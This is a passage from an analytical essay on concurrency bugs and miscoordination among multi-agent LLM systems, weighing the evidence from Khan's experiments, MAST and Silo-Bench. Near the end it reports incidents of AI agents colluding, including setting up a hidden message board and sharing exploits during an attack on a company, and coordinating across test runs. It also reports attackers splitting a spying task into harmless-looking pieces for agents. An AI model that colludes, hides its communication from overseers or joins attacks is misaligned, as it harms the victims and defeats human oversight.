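The CALM theorem gives a firmer reason, because it shows that non-monotonic tasks, such as deleting a file that nobody needs, require coordination however intelligent the agent is. Greater ability helps if it leads the agent to recognise such a task and take a lock or ask first, but without some coordination mechanism the agent can only make a good guess.

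Some recent models also guess badly. GPT-6 Luna agents kept choosing the same server as one another, and better reasoning about its own interests would not have helped any of them.

Faster models would leave less time for accidents, but perhaps not in proportion to their speed. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the tools took more time than the model on average, so a model ten times as fast would shorten the average step by only 37 percent. Running twice as many agents on the same files could easily cancel that gain.

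Better alignment has similar limits, because an agent that sincerely tries to help its user can still lack information about another user's agent. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that agents were ready to defer to one another during an unauthorised attack on another company partly because they had been trained to serve as subagents. Training that makes agents more cooperative may therefore reduce miscoordination but also increase collusion.

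Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, likewise suggest that better models alone will not be enough to prevent failures, citing Perrow's work showing that organisations of capable people can also fail badly. This is conjecture, and the models they studied are now old.

The third premise is thus right that no improvement in individual agents can guarantee a coherent result where the task requires coordination. It is weaker as a claim about frequency, because better agents will probably cause fewer failures. They also make coordination mechanisms work better. CoAgent, for instance, depends on agents judging its notices correctly.

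### Old bugs or a new class

Software engineers could fairly call these ordinary concurrency bugs. The lost update problem has been known for decades, and Khan does not claim to have discovered new phenomena. His example of effects that happen in the wrong order shows how ordinary the cause can be.

LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, has a component that runs an agent's tool calls. When an agent makes several calls in one turn, the component starts them all at once. Khan gave agents five tools for setting up a database, which had to run in order, from creating the database to sending it live traffic. GPT-4o mini put several calls in one turn in all 30 trials, and in 22 of them the effects occurred in the wrong order. In some runs, the system directed live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. The conversation log still listed the results in the right order, so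 a developer reading it would have seen nothing wrong.

Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so the rate is not a forecast for real systems. An ordinary software fix, running the calls one at a time, removed every reordering. Claude Haiku 4.5 never showed the fault in 60 turns because it made only one call per turn. Changing the model could therefore hide the bug, and another change could bring it back, whereas the software fix works for every model.

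Standard precautions can prevent many of the failures in this class. Developers using LangGraph can declare how to merge two updates to the same field. Users of Letta, a system that lets several agents share a block of memory, are advised to have each agent write in its own section. A team that neglects such precautions has made an engineering mistake, and describing it doesn't require a new category of AI risk.

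Khan nevertheless identifies three features of agents that older theory did not have to handle together. The time between reading and writing has no fixed limit, the set of available tools can change during a task, and many effects outside the database are irreversible. In an ordinary program, engineers can inspect two conflicting pieces of code, correct them once and test the correction, but agents given new tasks choose new combinations of reads and writes, so a particular conflict may never recur. The fix has to be in the software that all the agents use and has to work without knowing their plans.

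A few remedies, such as CoAgent's notices, do depend on the abilities of agents. The rest of the toolkit is familiar.

The remedies therefore differ little from what database and cluster engineers already do, but clearly differ from what developers do about misuse or harmful goals. Refusing dangerous requests and monitoring an agent's reasoning would not have corrected the canary. In practice, this puts much of the responsibility on whoever runs the shared systems, and less on the company that trained the model.

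### How often these failures occur

Even if this class of risk is real, it may be rare, and the most widely quoted figures do not establish how common it is. Yang and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that concurrency causes a substantial share of multi-agent failures, but Khan regards the categories in one of them as orthogonal to concurrency. What the studies counted mostly supports Khan's view.

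The first is MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues that sorts failures of seven multi-agent systems into 14 kinds, grouped under system design, inter-agent misalignment and checking of the finished task. Yang and colleagues cite inter-agent misalignment as 36.9 percent of failures and attribute it to stale reads and inconsistent state. That figure comes from 210 recorded runs, and the share was 32.3 percent in the full set of 1,642. Inter-agent misalignment includes six kinds of failure, and the last column below shows whether concurrency could cause each one, judging from its definition.

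| Kind of failure | What happens | Could concurrency cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | Unlikely |
| No request for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear information | Unlikely |
| Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | Unlikely |
| Information withholding | An agent fails to pass on something important | Sometimes |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another has told it | Sometimes |
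| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | Unlikely |

The largest of the six is reasoning-action mismatch, which accounts for 13.2 percent of all failures and can occur with a single agent. The two kinds that concurrency might sometimes cause together account for less than 3 percent. The taxonomy has no category for stale reads or lost updates. *ToMAS* (2026) interprets the whole group as a failure to track what other agents know and intend, which fits the definitions better.

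Khan points out that current benchmarks seldom make agents compete for shared data, so a taxonomy built from such runs would include few concurrency failures even if stale reads are common elsewhere.

The other study, *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested how well agents combine information. It gave each of up to 100 agents a private portion of some data and asked the group a question about the whole, such as which number was the largest. In 37.2 percent of the runs it analysed, agents submitted an answer before they had gathered enough information. In 29.9 percent, agents submitted conflicting answers.

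Yang and colleagues add these figures and present the total as 67.1 percent of failures. But both are shares of all 301 runs analysed, 153 of which succeeded, and 67 runs had both problems. The number of runs with at least one of them was

112 + 90 − 67 = 135,

or 45 percent of the total.

A more basic difficulty is that concurrent writes could corrupt little, because each agent's data stayed the same throughout and messages arrived in fixed rounds. In one run, an agent answered 208 instead of 114 after contacting only 28 of the 100 agents. Yang and colleagues are right that a waiting point was missing. A rule that made agents wait for everyone would have prevented the error, so it was a coordination failure in the distributed-systems sense. But the agent was also partly at fault, because it could have counted the missing replies.

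In another run, 100 agents computing a checksum produced 12 different answers. Since the data never changed, the differences must have come from missing information or faulty reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often had enough information but failed to combine it. Yang and colleagues accept that concurrency matters less when agents have separate inputs, as they did in this test. The two papers have three authors in common.

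Studies of agents that do share data are more informative. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* found that shared state and merging accounted for a third of the coordination failures among parallel coding agents. Khan also ran six scenarios based on public examples for LangGraph and a similar framework, AutoGen. The five scenarios without shared state produced no stale generation in 500 runs. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 runs. These rates come from one provider's model and one way of scheduling the agents, but they suggest that how a system shares data matters more than how many agents it has.

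However, Khan found that LangGraph and Letta reload the current shared state whenever an agent generates text, which leaves little opportunity for one agent to act on a value that another has since changed. He has not yet found a deployed framework that keeps an old reading throughout a long generation. This simple design choice can remove much of the danger, but it would not protect a coding agent that reads a file with a tool and keeps the text in its context. How often these failures occur in real use is unknown.

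### How much harm they do

The documented failures in real use are mostly minor. In ByteDance's deer-flow, a to-do list vanished when the agents finished working because a later step had overwritten it with an empty value. Two instances of Claude Code overwrote one database migration with another, and Sim's agent erased a colleague's text. All of these failures wasted somebody's time, but the damage was largely repairable.

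Khan also found 34 outside projects whose public records mention an error that LangGraph raises when two steps write to the same field at once. These records show that such collisions happen outside laboratories, but in each case the software blocked the write instead of silently losing data. When Khan tested Letta's shared memory without precautions, four agents repeatedly added their next steps to a common plan, and 18 of 24 additions disappeared without an error.

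In the best-known multi-agent incidents of the past year, the agents worked together too well or for the wrong people, so these incidents are not evidence that miscoordination among benign agents causes serious harm. OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board and shared exploits during an attack on the company Hugging Face. Instances of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories across test runs. A hacking group divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to Claude agents. Anderson describes all three incidents.

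Public reports probably undercount silent failures. A refused write produces an error message that people can search for, but a lost update may leave a plausible file with one paragraph missing. The faulty canary raised no alarm, and the log of the misordered database setup looked correct. Companies also have little reason to publish damage to their internal systems. Undercounting is a reason for uncertainty, but it isn't evidence of severe cases.

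Reid and colleagues leave severity out of their analysis because it depends heavily on where an organisation uses its agents. That seems right for the whole class. The same lost update can delete a line from a wiki or a safety limit from a control system. The AWS outage of October 2025, which disrupted a large cloud region, began with a race condition between ordinary programs. Agents with the same access could cause damage on that scale, so for now the permissions people give them are a better guide to severity than the type of failure.
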